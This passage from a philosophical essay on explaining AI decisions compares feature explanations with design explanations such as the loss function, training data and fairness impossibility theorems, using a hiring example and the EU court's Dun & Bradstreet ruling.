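A prediction that holds for one random seed may also fail for another. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the seed to explain one specific model, and they suggest averaging over seeds to learn about the training procedure. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, instead predict the spread of outputs over many runs. In one small experiment, they found that removing a single example barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Checking such claims takes a lot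 of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) describes 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of removing 50 examples, one at a time, from a small language model's training data.

### Design, data or both

The representer formula gives Kasirzadeh's claim a precise form. At an optimum with a penalty, the slope of the loss appears in the expression for every prediction, but only as one factor in a product. The second employee's contribution of 4 years is the model's error of 2/3 of a year, times that employee's 2 years, times the applicant's 3. The 4 years can't be split into a part due to the loss and a part due to the data, just as a rectangle's area can't be split into a part due to its width and a part due to its height.

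We can still ask what changing one factor would have done. The applicant with 3 years gets the job under squared error and would have got it under absolute error too, so the choice between them doesn't explain the decision. Without the second employee, her prediction would have been 1.5 and the program would have rejected her, so that employee does explain the decision. The strength of the penalty also explains it, because the program would have rejected her if the company had multiplied the squared weight by anything above 1 instead of by 0.5, which would have brought her prediction below 3.

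Data attribution normally varies only the data. Ilyas and Engstrom treat the architecture, the optimiser and its settings as fixed, so a list of influential employees explains an output only if that design is taken as given. The mathematics doesn't require a fixed design, because the same kind of slope exists for any design choice that engineers can vary smoothly. In the small example, raising the penalty's multiplier from 0.5 to 0.6 should lower the applicant's prediction by about 0.117 according to the slope, and the true fall is 0.113. A company could therefore measure its penalty's influence on her result in the same way as a past employee's.

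## Mathematical limits that bind every learner

The company could have changed its loss, penalty or training data, but some theorems limit what a program can do whatever its designers choose. An explanation that cites such a limit resembles Lange's example of the strawberries, because it shows that the outcome had to happen. But most of these limits concern error rates or whole functions, so it takes further work to show that they explain what happened to one person.

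### Error rates in two groups

Suppose a court uses a program that flags defendants who seem likely to reoffend. It scores two groups of 100 defendants. The base rate, which is the share who go on to reoffend, is 50% in the first group and 20% in the second. The developer wants the program to work equally well for both. In each group, its miss rate is 0.2, so it fails to flag a fifth of the people who reoffend, and its precision is 0.8, so four fifths of the people it flags do reoffend.

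These figures determine how many people the program flags wrongly. In the first group, it flags 40 of the 50 who reoffend. Those 40 must be 80% of everyone it flags, so it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly. In the second group, it flags 16 of the 20 who reoffend. Those 16 must also be 80% of everyone it flags, so it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly. The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders the program flags. It is 10 out of 50, or 0.2, in the first group and 4 out of 80, or 0.05, in the second.

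Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}),$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate, $p$ is the base rate, PPV is the precision and FNR is the miss rate. If the precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups, only the first fraction differs. Here it is 1 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, so one false-positive rate must be four times the other. (The exception is a program that never flags anybody wrongly, since both rates are then zero.)

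Chouldechova applied the formula to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who didn't reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that the program's precision was about equal for both groups. The two findings are compatible because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in these data reoffended, so with equal precision some error rate had to differ. With equal miss rates too, the false-positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The real gap was larger, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

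The theorem explains why there was a gap rather than none, as long as we take the equal precision as given. A developer could have equalised something else. With the two groups of 100, the options include these:

| Equal in both groups | First group (50% reoffend) | Second group (20% reoffend) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision 0.8, miss rate 0.2 | False-positive rate 0.2 | False-positive rate 0.05 |
| Precision 0.8, false-positive rate 0.05 | Miss rate 0.8 | Miss rate 0.2 |
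| Miss rate 0.2, false-positive rate 0.2 | Precision 0.8 | Precision 0.5 |

The theorem explains why every row contains a difference, but a design choice determines which row applies. That choice can matter a great deal to a defendant. The program flags only a quarter as many people in the first group under the second option as under the first. Chouldechova estimates that using the second option for COMPAS, which means equalising false-positive rates while keeping precision equal, would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

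Suppose that a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, and that the developer chose the first option. Among people who wouldn't have reoffended, the average extra time is 2.4 months in the first group and 0.6 in the second. The theorem explains this difference of 1.8 months. But each person serves either 12 extra months or none, and the theorem doesn't determine who serves them. If the program had cleared one of the 10 people it wrongly flagged and flagged one of the 40 it rightly cleared, every rate would have stayed the same.

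The formula also describes recorded outcomes, which may differ from the true ones. In the FBI statistics that Chouldechova cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people who reoffend are never recorded as reoffenders. If police catch members of one group more often, the recorded base rates could differ even if the true rates were the same. The theorem would still explain the gap in the recorded error rates, but people might care about the gap in the true error rates instead.

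### The same limit for probability scores

Many programs return a probability rather than a flag, and a similar limit applies to these scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no method can meet three fair-sounding conditions at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 60% of the people in a group who score 0.6 do reoffend. The people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should the people who don't.

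The proof is short. Let $x$ be the average score of people who don't reoffend and $y$ the average score of people who do. By the second and third conditions, these averages are the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. For the two groups of 100, this gives

$$50x + 50y = 50 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 80x + 20y = 20.$$

The first equation reduces to $x + y = 1$ and the second to $4x + y = 1$, so $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. The program therefore has to give a score of 0 to everyone who won't reoffend and 1 to everyone who will. If the base rates had been equal, the two equations would have been the same, and the program could have met all three conditions by giving everybody a score equal to the base rate.

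Relaxing the three conditions slightly doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a method can nearly meet all three only if it predicts nearly perfectly or the groups have nearly equal base rates.

The proof doesn't depend on a loss, an optimiser or a computer, so it also applies to a panel of judges. Suppose a company trains 100 programs with different losses on groups with different base rates, and every one breaks at least one condition. The theorem shows that this was no coincidence, as the doughnut argument did for Lange's pendulums. Buijsman reasonably treats the theorem as an explanation by constraint, although his list of conditions replaces calibration with an equal chance of a positive prediction, which is a different requirement.

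### A disc inside a ring

The fairness theorems hold for every program. Other theorems hold for every program of a certain shape, so they combine a mathematical limit with a design choice. For example, Olah's network with a single hidden unit can't separate the middle of a line from both ends. The main example in his blog post *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), where this network appears, has two dimensions. The points of class A fill a small disc, and the points of class B fill a ring around it. Olah claims that no network, however deep, can separate the two classes unless one of its layers has at least three hidden units.

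In his argument, a layer with two units multiplies each point on a flat sheet by a matrix, shifts it, and then applies tanh, a smooth, steadily rising function, to each coordinate. If the matrix can be inverted, the layer stretches and bends the sheet but never tears or folds it, so the ring still surrounds the disc after any number of these layers. The network's last step draws a straight line between the classes, and no straight line can put the disc on one side and the whole ring on the other. If the matrix can't be inverted, it squashes the sheet onto a line or a point, and the network fails because some points from the disc land on top of points from the ring. A third unit adds a dimension, in which the network can lift the disc out of the ring and pass a flat plane between them.

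Even so, the two-unit network in Olah's demonstration labelled 80% of the points correctly.

According to *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018), if no layer has more units than the input has dimensions, then for certain activation functions the region a network assigns to each class is in one piece. Such a network can't separate Olah's points on a line, where class B is in two pieces. This result alone doesn't rule out separating the disc from the ring, since each is in one piece. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* considers classes linked like two rings of a chain, which no flat surface can separate.

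Rabiza uses Olah's points on a line to illustrate what he calls a topological explanation, one that cites a structural property that survives stretching and bending, or a pattern of connections in a network. He takes four conditions from the philosopher Daniel Kostić, which apply to the example as follows:

1. The system has some topological property. The network has one hidden unit.
2. The system has some empirical property that we want to explain. The network fails to classify the points.
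3. If the topological property had been different, the empirical one would have been different too. With two or more hidden units, the network would have succeeded.
4. The first fact answers the question of why the second holds.

The third condition is too strong, since a second unit makes success possible but not certain. We can avoid this problem by asking instead why the network *couldn't* have succeeded. It had one hidden unit, and with two it could have. This explanation is exactly true and needs no assumptions about the optimiser.

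Rabiza also overgeneralises from the example when he infers that data with $n$ dimensions always need a layer of $n+1$ units. If the disc and the ring lay side by side, a single straight line would separate them. The limit depends on both how the classes are arranged and how wide the network is.

### Candidate explanations

Rabiza then applies Kostić's conditions to published research on the topology of networks and their data. Many of these studies present a topological property as explanatory, but he finds that they establish only a correlation, and he calls such accounts "candidate explanations". For example, Corneanu and colleagues (2020) measured how the activity of different units in a network rises and falls together, and used the shape of that pattern to predict the network's accuracy on new images. Their estimates were off by between 4.6% and 8.45%. This is useful to an engineer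 without test data, but a property can predict accuracy without making any difference to it.

Some studies come closer because the researchers changed the property and watched the result. Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2019) had noticed that the small filters in the first layer of an image network tend to form a loop, and that networks with a clearer loop do better on new data. So they trained networks to read handwritten digits with the first layer fixed to an ideal loop, fixed to random filters, or left free to learn. The networks with the ideal loop did much better than the others when tested on photographs of house numbers. As Rabiza points out, this shows that adding a loop helps. Gabrielsson and Carlsson didn't test whether removing a loop that a network has already learned does any harm.

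Rabiza is more lenient towards Stier and Granitzer (2019), who generated 10,000 networks at random and found that those with a greater mix of short and long paths classified digits more accurately. He accepts the mix of paths as an explanation because there are good theoretical reasons to expect it to help. But the networks ranged from 97 to 4,365 connections, and we can't tell from the correlation alone whether the mix of paths mattered or something else that varied with it.

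Nearly all of this research is about accuracy, which is a pattern over many outputs. The exceptions in Rabiza's survey are methods such as CF-GNNExplainer, which looks for the smallest change that reverses one prediction. Suppose a program predicts from a web of friendships that someone will take up basketball. The method deletes friendships from the web, runs the program again, and finds which deletions change the prediction. Rerunning the program confirms that Kostić's third condition is met for a particular output. But the friendships are part of the input, so this is a feature explanation, even though it is stated in topological terms.

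### Dependence that the rule creates

Rabiza makes a further objection to a classifier called GSNAc, which its developers used to label the nerve cells of a small worm. GSNAc compares a cell's connections with those of labelled cells and gives it the label of the cells it most resembles. If the cell's connections had been different enough, its label would have been different. Rabiza doesn't dispute this but calls the dependence "minimal and trivial", because it holds only by the classifier's own rule and no mathematical fact requires a cell with those connections to belong to that class.

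This could also seem like an objection to citing the loss. The company chose squared error, so perhaps it is just as trivial that the program's prediction depends on it.

GSNAc's rule directly specifies which label a cell gets, but squared error doesn't specify which prediction Nora should get. To get from the loss to her prediction of 4 years, we need the theorem that the mean minimises squared error, the record of the five employees like her, and evidence that training came close enough to the minimum. Any of these could have failed. The cut-off is the part of the company's system that resembles GSNAc's rule. "The program rejected you because it predicted less than 3 years, and we reject everyone below 3" is true by the company's stipulation.

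Yet applicants may badly want to know the cut-off. In the earlier example, the company rejected an applicant with a 0.7 chance of success because it had set its threshold at 0.8, and no better explanation was available. So a dependence that is trivial to a mathematician can still answer someone's question. Rabiza's objection shows that GSNAc's labels have no distinctively mathematical explanation, but not that they have no explanation at all.

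He also suggests that we can meet a higher standard by showing that the same label follows under other reasonable methods based on similarity. This test doesn't transfer directly to the loss. If every reasonable loss gave Nora the same result, the choice of loss would make no difference to her, and her record and the training data would be the better explanation. The earlier requirement, that the loss make a difference across many random seeds, is a better test for the loss.

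### The No Free Lunch theorems

People sometimes cite the No Free Lunch theorems to show that no learning algorithm is better than any other. The theorems are more specific than that. The version for learning comes from the mathematician David Wolpert, who published it in 1996. Take a finite set of possible inputs and $k$ possible labels, and suppose that an algorithm has seen a training set $d$ without errors. Let $F$ be the set of all functions that agree with $d$, and let $U$ be the set of inputs that don't appear in it. If $h$ is the rule that the algorithm learns, then

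$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\;\frac{\text{number of inputs in } U \text{ where } h \text{ and } f \text{ differ}}{|U|} \;=\; 1-\frac1k.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $h$. If we count every possible truth equally, all algorithms therefore have the same average error on unseen inputs as random guessing.

For example, two yes-or-no features give four kinds of applicant. Suppose the company's record covers two of these kinds, and everyone in it succeeded. One program predicts that the other two kinds will also succeed, and another predicts that both will fail. In reality, both unseen kinds could succeed, both could fail, or only one could succeed, which can happen in two ways. Across these four cases, the first program gets 2, 0, 1 and 1 predictions right and the second gets 0, 2, 1 and 1, so each averages one out of two.

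A year later, Wolpert and William Macready proved a version for optimisation. It covers procedures that try candidates one at a time, never repeat one, and choose the next using only the scores they have seen. If the set of candidates and the list of possible scores are both finite, the number of ways to assign scores to candidates that lead to any given sequence of scores is the same for every such procedure. The theorem doesn't directly cover gradient descent, because gradient descent also uses the slope at each point.

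Neither theorem can explain why a program rejected a particular applicant. In the example, one program accepts applicants of the unseen kinds and the other rejects them, and the theorem holds for both. The theorem also averages over every possible truth, while the company faces only one, in which similar applicants probably tend to have similar careers.

The learning theorem explains why no program can be better than all others on every possible problem. A program that does better than chance on new applicants must rely on an assumption that happens to fit them, such as that people who stayed longer in earlier jobs tend to stay longer in new ones. This supports one part of Kasirzadeh's view, that no program can learn from data without design choices. But we can't use the theorem to work out which of those choices affected Nora.

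### The information bottleneck

Mathematical principles can also seem to explain how networks behave when the networks don't actually follow them. Large networks have enough parameters to memorise their training data, yet they often do well on new examples. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, explained this with the information bottleneck, a principle for summarising data. If $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the label and $T$ is a summary of the input, such as the activity of one layer, the best summary minimises

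$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

Here $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to information about the label. A good summary therefore keeps what helps to predict the label and drops the rest. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that training has two phases. In the first, the network stores more and more information about the input. In the second, it compresses that information and ends up near the best possible trade-off. They attributed the compression to the randomness in training and thought this compression was why networks do well on new data.

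Räz built a philosophical account on this idea in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* (2022). He drew on Wesley Salmon's view that we explain an event by placing it in a group that we can't divide further in a way that changes the event's probability. If references affect an applicant's chance of success but eye colour doesn't, we should divide applicants by references and ignore eye colour. Räz proved that Salmon's divisions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics, the smallest summaries that keep everything relevant. The information bottleneck is a looser version of the same idea, so a network that followed it would group its inputs in much the same way.

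In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues then tested the claims about training and found that the compression phase depended mainly on the activation function. Networks with tanh units compressed, while networks with the more common ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, generally did not. With a weight of 1, a tanh unit turns inputs of 1 and 2 into 0.76 and 0.96. With a weight of 10, it turns both into 1.00, so a measurement that groups similar values no longer separates the two inputs. A ReLU unit with the same weight returns 10 and 20. The measured information therefore falls in tanh networks as the weights grow during training, but not in ReLU networks.

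Saxe and colleagues also found networks that did well on new data without compressing, and they saw compression in networks trained without randomness in the steps. Buijsman suggests that networks would have overfitted much more without the compression phase. The uncompressed networks are close to a direct test of that claim, and they count against it. Saxe and colleagues did find support for one part of the theory. When some of the inputs were irrelevant to the task, networks discarded information about those inputs, even while the total information they stored kept rising.

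Räz's equivalence is a theorem, so no experiment can refute it, but the experiments cast doubt on whether trained networks come close enough to the optimum for his account to apply. The fairness theorems avoid this problem because they don't assume that a program has optimised anything. Even if the bottleneck theory had been right, it would have explained why networks generally do well on new examples, not why a network returned a particular answer.

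### When a limit settles one output

A limit on a whole function can determine a single output if enough of the other outputs are already fixed. A network with one input and one hidden unit can change its label only once as the input increases. Suppose the company's program is such a network and its input is average job length. If it rejects one applicant whose jobs averaged 1 year and another whose jobs averaged 8, it must also reject everyone in between, even if people who averaged 4 years were the best employees in the company's records.

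The theorem therefore explains why the program didn't accept only the applicant who averaged 4 years. No network of that shape could have accepted her while rejecting the other two, and the design choice responsible is its width. The theorem doesn't explain why the program didn't accept her along with the applicant who averaged 8 years, because one cut between 1 and 4 years would have accepted both. To explain that, she would have to look at the training data and at where training left the cut.

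The same approach doesn't work with No Free Lunch, because a program's outputs for all the other applicants don't determine its output for the last one. With the fairness formula, if we know 99 of the 100 decisions in a group and require the precision to be exactly 0.8, the last decision may follow. But precision is normally calculated from the decisions, so it doesn't explain any of them unless the developer adjusted the decisions to reach that figure.

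The simplest limit is that a deterministic program must treat people with the same recorded features alike. No loss, optimiser or amount of training data could have led the program to accept Nora and reject another applicant with identical recorded features, even if Nora would have stayed far longer. To tell them apart, the company would have had to record something else about them.

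## How design explanations differ from feature explanations

A program that must treat people with the same recorded features alike can treat two applicants differently only when their features differ. Feature explanations are therefore the obvious choice for explaining a single decision, and most explainable AI tools provide them. Some tools give an attribution, which divides a prediction among the features. Others give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the features that would have changed the decision.

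Suppose the company's program multiplies an applicant's average job length by 1.2 and adds 0.3 for each reference. Nora averaged 1.5 years and has one reference, so the program predicts 2.1 years. The average applicant, with 2.5 years and two references, gets 3.6. An attribution divides the gap of 1.5 years into 1.2 for Nora's shorter jobs and 0.3 for the missing reference. If the cut-off is 3 years, a counterfactual explanation could be that Nora would have got the job with an average of 2.25 years or with three more references.

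The attribution depends on the comparison. If Aron averaged 2.5 years and also has one reference, he scores 3.3, and his lead over Nora comes entirely from job length. Her number of references lowers her score relative to the average applicant's but doesn't contribute to the gap between her and Aron.

Nobody can read such figures off a large network, so the tools often estimate them by changing one feature at a time and watching the output. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, the philosopher Zerilli describes how LIME, one such tool, revealed that a network distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. If the network calls a husky in the snow a wolf, the snow explains the mistake. But to explain why the network learned to rely on snow, we need the training data, in which the wolves generally had snow behind them and the huskies didn't.

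### Does the trained program make the loss redundant?

Once training ends, the loss function plays no further part in any decision. If $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained parameters and $x$ for Nora's features, her prediction is $f_{\hat\theta}(x)$, which doesn't contain the loss. An engineer could have typed in 1.2 and 0.3 by hand, and Nora would still have got 2.1. One can therefore object that the trained program and her features completely explain her rejection, and that the loss adds nothing.

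Potochnik lets an explanation omit any cause that would hardly change the probability of the outcome, which seems to support this objection. The trained program, the cut-off and Nora's features already make her rejection certain, so adding the loss function to the explanation can't change its probability.

However, the same reasoning would exclude Nora's features. The program returned 2.1 and the cut-off is 3, which makes her rejection certain. Once we know these two numbers, learning her job history can't change the probability of rejection, yet her job history still mattered to the decision. A fact can matter to an outcome even when a later step in the calculation settles it. The same reasoning would also exclude the trained program, because it adds nothing once we know the data, target, model, loss, optimiser, seed, cut-off and Nora's features, which together settle the outcome.

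The objection holds for some questions. If Nora plans to apply to the same program next week, she takes the program as given, and knowing the loss won't help her. But if she thinks the program itself is unreasonable, an explanation that starts from the trained program doesn't address her question.

### Nora and Aron

Another objection follows from Lipton's condition. Nora and Aron faced the same loss, and something they share can't be what separates them.

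The strength of this objection depends on how long employees like Aron stayed. The five employees like Nora stayed for 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 years. Suppose that three employees were like Aron and stayed for 3, 4 and 5 years. Suppose also that training comes close enough to the ideal minimiser that the model's prediction for Nora and for Aron is the mean stay of employees like them under squared error, and the median under absolute error.

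| Applicant | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | 4, hired | 2, rejected |
| Aron | 4, hired | 4, hired |

If the company uses absolute error, the program hires Aron and rejects Nora. Nora would have got the job with Aron's features, or with her own if the company had used squared error. Aron gets the job under either loss, so only Nora's result depends on the choice of loss. A full explanation of why the program hired him and rejected her therefore has to cite both her features and the loss.

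A height limit at a fairground works in the same way. Every child faces the same limit, so their heights, not the limit, distinguish a child who gets on the ride from one who doesn't. But if a lower limit would have let both children on, the limit is part of the reason why one of them can't ride.

The loss also determines which fact about people like Nora counted against her. Her features counted against her because most people who share them left early, which matters under absolute error but not under squared error. On average, those people stayed for 4 years, the same as people with Aron's features. If the company ignores the loss when it explains the output by her features, it can easily make the mistake of telling her that people like her leave sooner on average than people like Aron.

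Attributions also change with the loss. An attribution that compares Nora with Aron has a 2-year gap to divide among their features under absolute error but no gap under squared error, even though the applicants and the past employees are the same in both cases.

Not every such comparison needs to mention the loss. Suppose a third applicant, Clara, resembles employees who stayed for 1, 2 and 3 years. Their mean and median are both 2, so the program would reject her whether it used squared or absolute error. If she asks why the program hired Aron and not her, the company can answer using only the two applicants' features and the records of employees like them.

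### Which questions each kind answers

Many disputes about the right explanation come from people taking different things as given. The table assumes that the company used absolute error.

| Why-question | Taken as given | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the program reject Nora and hire Aron? | The trained program | Feature: their job histories differ |
| Why did it reject Nora when a different CV would have got her in? | The trained program | Feature: her earlier jobs were too short |
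| Why did the difference between Nora and Aron affect the result? | Both applicants' features | Design: the company used absolute error |
| Why did the program reject a CV that it accepted last year? | Nora's features and the cut-off | Design: the company retrained it with new data or a new loss |
| Why does the program rely on job length? | The list of features | Design: job length helped to predict stays in the training data |
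| Why does the company care how long people stay? | The whole system | Neither: staff turnover costs it money |

Kasirzadeh also matches explanations to questions, and she thinks researchers have concentrated on too few of them. But her matching is awkward for her own argument, because she lists the question of how the loss function affects the algorithm's predictions among those that feature explanations answer. She assigns to design explanations the questions about training data, the learning process and how the program represents Nora. A feature explanation can't answer the question about the loss, because it describes one trained program and answering the question requires comparing two.

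### Looking for understanding in the recipe

The trained program may be a complete explanation of a large network's output, but one that nobody can use. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Engineers can inspect every weight and still not know how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording therefore look for understanding in the architecture, the loss function and the learning rule.

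The argument depends on how far we can compress a system's description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go at the level of the best programs. Researchers also had trouble compressing networks that recognise everyday images below about 100,000 parameters, and even the smaller versions made no sense to a human reader.

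Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the complexity of the world. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, facts that no one could work out from general principles. A network that does well on everyday images has to store a great many such facts. The code that trains it can be short because it doesn't have to contain them. The code is also more useful for building a different system, since the trained weights are of little use outside the task they already perform.

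This is a good argument for studying design to understand how such systems come to work, which was the two authors' aim. They were writing mainly for neuroscientists, whom they urged to study how brains learn instead of trying to describe every connection. The argument is much weaker as a reason to explain a single output by the system's design. The code is the same whichever picture the network receives, and it doesn't contain the training data. In Nora's case, the recipe includes absolute error but not the five employees like her, and we can't derive the prediction of 2 years from the loss without them.

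Lillicrap and Kording also left open the possibility that someone might find a compact way to describe trained networks. We would then have less reason to settle for describing the design choices used to build and train them.

### Beliefs and goals

Zerilli argues that we can often judge an automated decision using the kind of explanation we accept from people, which cites beliefs and goals. When a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to know which considerations persuaded most of its members, and scans of the members' brains wouldn't help. Zerilli follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treats a chess computer as if it wanted to win and knew the rules, because this makes its moves easier to predict. Zerilli doesn't claim that programs literally have beliefs.

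For a program that rates prisoners up for parole, the equivalent of a belief might be the rule "high risk if the offence scores above 8 and the prisoner is over 21, otherwise low risk". Anyone who knows this rule can predict that an 18-year-old with an offence scored at 7 will get a low rating. A short rule can predict much of the output of even a complicated program. Zerilli cites Dressel and Farid, who in 2018 could predict the ratings of a tool with 137 variables using only a person's age and number of previous convictions.

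Zerilli asks that an explanation be brief and predict what the program will do. An explanation can meet both conditions without citing what the program used. Suppose a program never receives a person's race but does receive age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. An explanation that cites race might predict the program's ratings well. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it reveals a real pattern.

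Zerilli accepts that a predictive program's goal is rather trivial, because the program only assigns a score. The loss makes the goal less trivial. Two programs with different losses could learn from the same record of people like Nora, with the same goal of predicting how long she would stay, and one could return 4 years and the other 2. Someone who knew the record and the goal but not the loss couldn't predict which number a program would return. Zerilli could reply that the relevant belief is "people like Nora stay 2 years", which predicts the output. But Nora would still need to know whether that figure is an average or a median to judge whether it was a fair basis for rejecting her.

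He also describes cases in which we need a deeper explanation. One program found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the program to decide who could safely go home, "this patient has asthma" might be a correct feature explanation of a dangerous recommendation. To see the danger, the hospital would need to know where the pattern in the training data came from.

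In Dennett's vocabulary, a "design" explanation describes how the parts of a system work together. So when Zerilli prefers explanations that cite beliefs and goals over design explanations, the contrast is mainly with accounts of a network's inner workings. This is no reason to avoid telling Nora which target or loss the company chose, which may take only a sentence.

### Explanations as guides to change

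*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* judges an explanation by what it helps somebody to change, and sorts explanations into four types. Diagnostic explanations identify what inside a trained model led to a particular output, and the paper includes feature attributions among them. Expectation explanations describe a model's general behaviour, often by citing its architecture. Explications make an output understandable to a particular person, and role explanations say whether the model should be used for its task at all. Design information would mostly fall under expectation explanations. This classification is usually right, but Nora's result under absolute error is an exception, because the choice of loss changes that particular output.

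*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* also warns against stopping at diagnosis. After a plane crash, investigators recover the flight recorder, which preserves the state of the plane in its last moments. They then look at maintenance, pilots' procedures and regulations, because their report has to recommend how to prevent the next crash. An attribution for Nora similarly describes the program at the moment of decision, but the company may need to change something it did much earlier.

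Woodward also thinks an explanation needs a generalisation that covers both what happened and at least one case in which the outcome would have been different. A single counterfactual, such as "Three more references would have got you in", gives Nora the case but not the generalisation. She has to guess the rule, and in a network, where the effect of a reference may depend on everything else in her application, she could easily guess wrong. "Each reference adds 0.3 years, and you needed 3" states the rule.

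Christopher Hitchcock and Woodward consider an explanation deeper when it answers more questions about what would have happened otherwise. Design explanations can do very well by this standard. The rule that absolute error favours the median applies to every program that comes close to minimising that error, whatever features it uses, while the rule about references applies to one trained program. But Nora's result doesn't follow from the general rule without the record of people like her, so the rule doesn't replace the feature explanation.

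### What a rejected person can use

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered how much a company must explain to someone in a position like Nora's. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy.

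Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the firm had arrived at the score. The information suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

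A Vienna court then had to decide what the firm must hand over, and it appointed an expert. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the law requires.

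The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The firm must give it in a concise and intelligible form, even if the calculation is complex. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The right is meant to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do if they don't understand the reasons for it.

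The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual feature explanation. The judgment doesn't mention loss functions or training, so it doesn't settle whether a company must ever disclose them. Its wording may support an argument that a company must disclose them, since the court said that "logic" can cover a wide range of things and that the right extends to all relevant information about the procedure and principles. According to the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that doesn't bind the court, the person must be able to understand which data the firm used and how.

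The court's reason for rejecting a bare formula still allows a company to explain design in plain language. A company that used absolute error could tell Nora: "Most people with your job history left within two years. We went by the typical stay. If we had gone by the average, you would have passed." She could follow this without mathematics and use it to contest the decision in a way that a list of better CVs wouldn't allow. CK's case also shows that design information can be useless on its own. "We gave your data equal weighting" describes a design choice, but CK couldn't learn from it which data had counted against her or what would have changed the result.

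Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a firm that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore couldn't keep its rule that trade secrets normally override the right of access. This procedure could suit design information well, because Nora can't check which loss the company used, but an expert working for a court could read the code.

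A regulator may also need design information. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* quotes the European Commission's 2021 proposal for AI rules, which would require the documentation for a high-risk system to include what the system "is designed to optimize for". Kasirzadeh's maximalist explanation could serve as the regulator's file, and a shorter account for Nora could be drawn from it.

A study by Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) provides some evidence on whether people can use the kind of explanation that the court suggested. It tested explanations of a program that advised on insulin doses. Some participants saw two comparison cases for each decision, with the most relevant factor highlighted. They did no better than people with no explanation at identifying the factor behind the program's advice or predicting its next advice. Others saw a rule, for example that the program would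 have advised a normal dose if the patient had drunk at most one unit of alcohol. They were better at identifying the factor but no better at predicting the advice.

So a counterfactual rule may help someone like CK see which of her data mattered, without showing her how the program would treat a different application. Both kinds of explanation in the experiment were about the inputs, so the results don't show whether design information would help. Researchers could test this by telling some rejected applicants which CV would have passed, telling others how the company turned data on how long past employees stayed into a prediction, and giving a third group both explanations, then asking all three groups whether they had good grounds to contest the decision.

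## Whether design explanations are causal

If the company tells Nora that it used the typical stay rather than the average, it describes a decision it made before she applied, which sounds like an ordinary cause of her rejection. But that decision led to a prediction of 2 years partly because of a theorem, that the median minimises absolute error, and it is hard to see how a theorem could cause anything. Philosophers also disagree about whether a trained program's calculation is a causal process.

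### A network as a causal process

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks need no new theory of explanation, because four existing accounts cover them. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in tests it agreed with experts 77% of the time.

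Wesley Salmon's account, one of the four, defines a causal process as one that carries its own structure, or a mark made on it, continuously through space and time, as a sound wave does. A causal interaction occurs when two such processes meet and change each other. For example, we can explain noise cancellation by saying that a sound wave met another with the opposite phase. Erasmus and colleagues describe the network in the same terms, with the operations of each layer as causal processes and the signals between units as causal interactions. They also think we could describe the network as a mechanism, either at the level of its units and connections or at the level of the computer's circuits. They would stop at the units and connections unless something about the hardware turned out to affect the classification.

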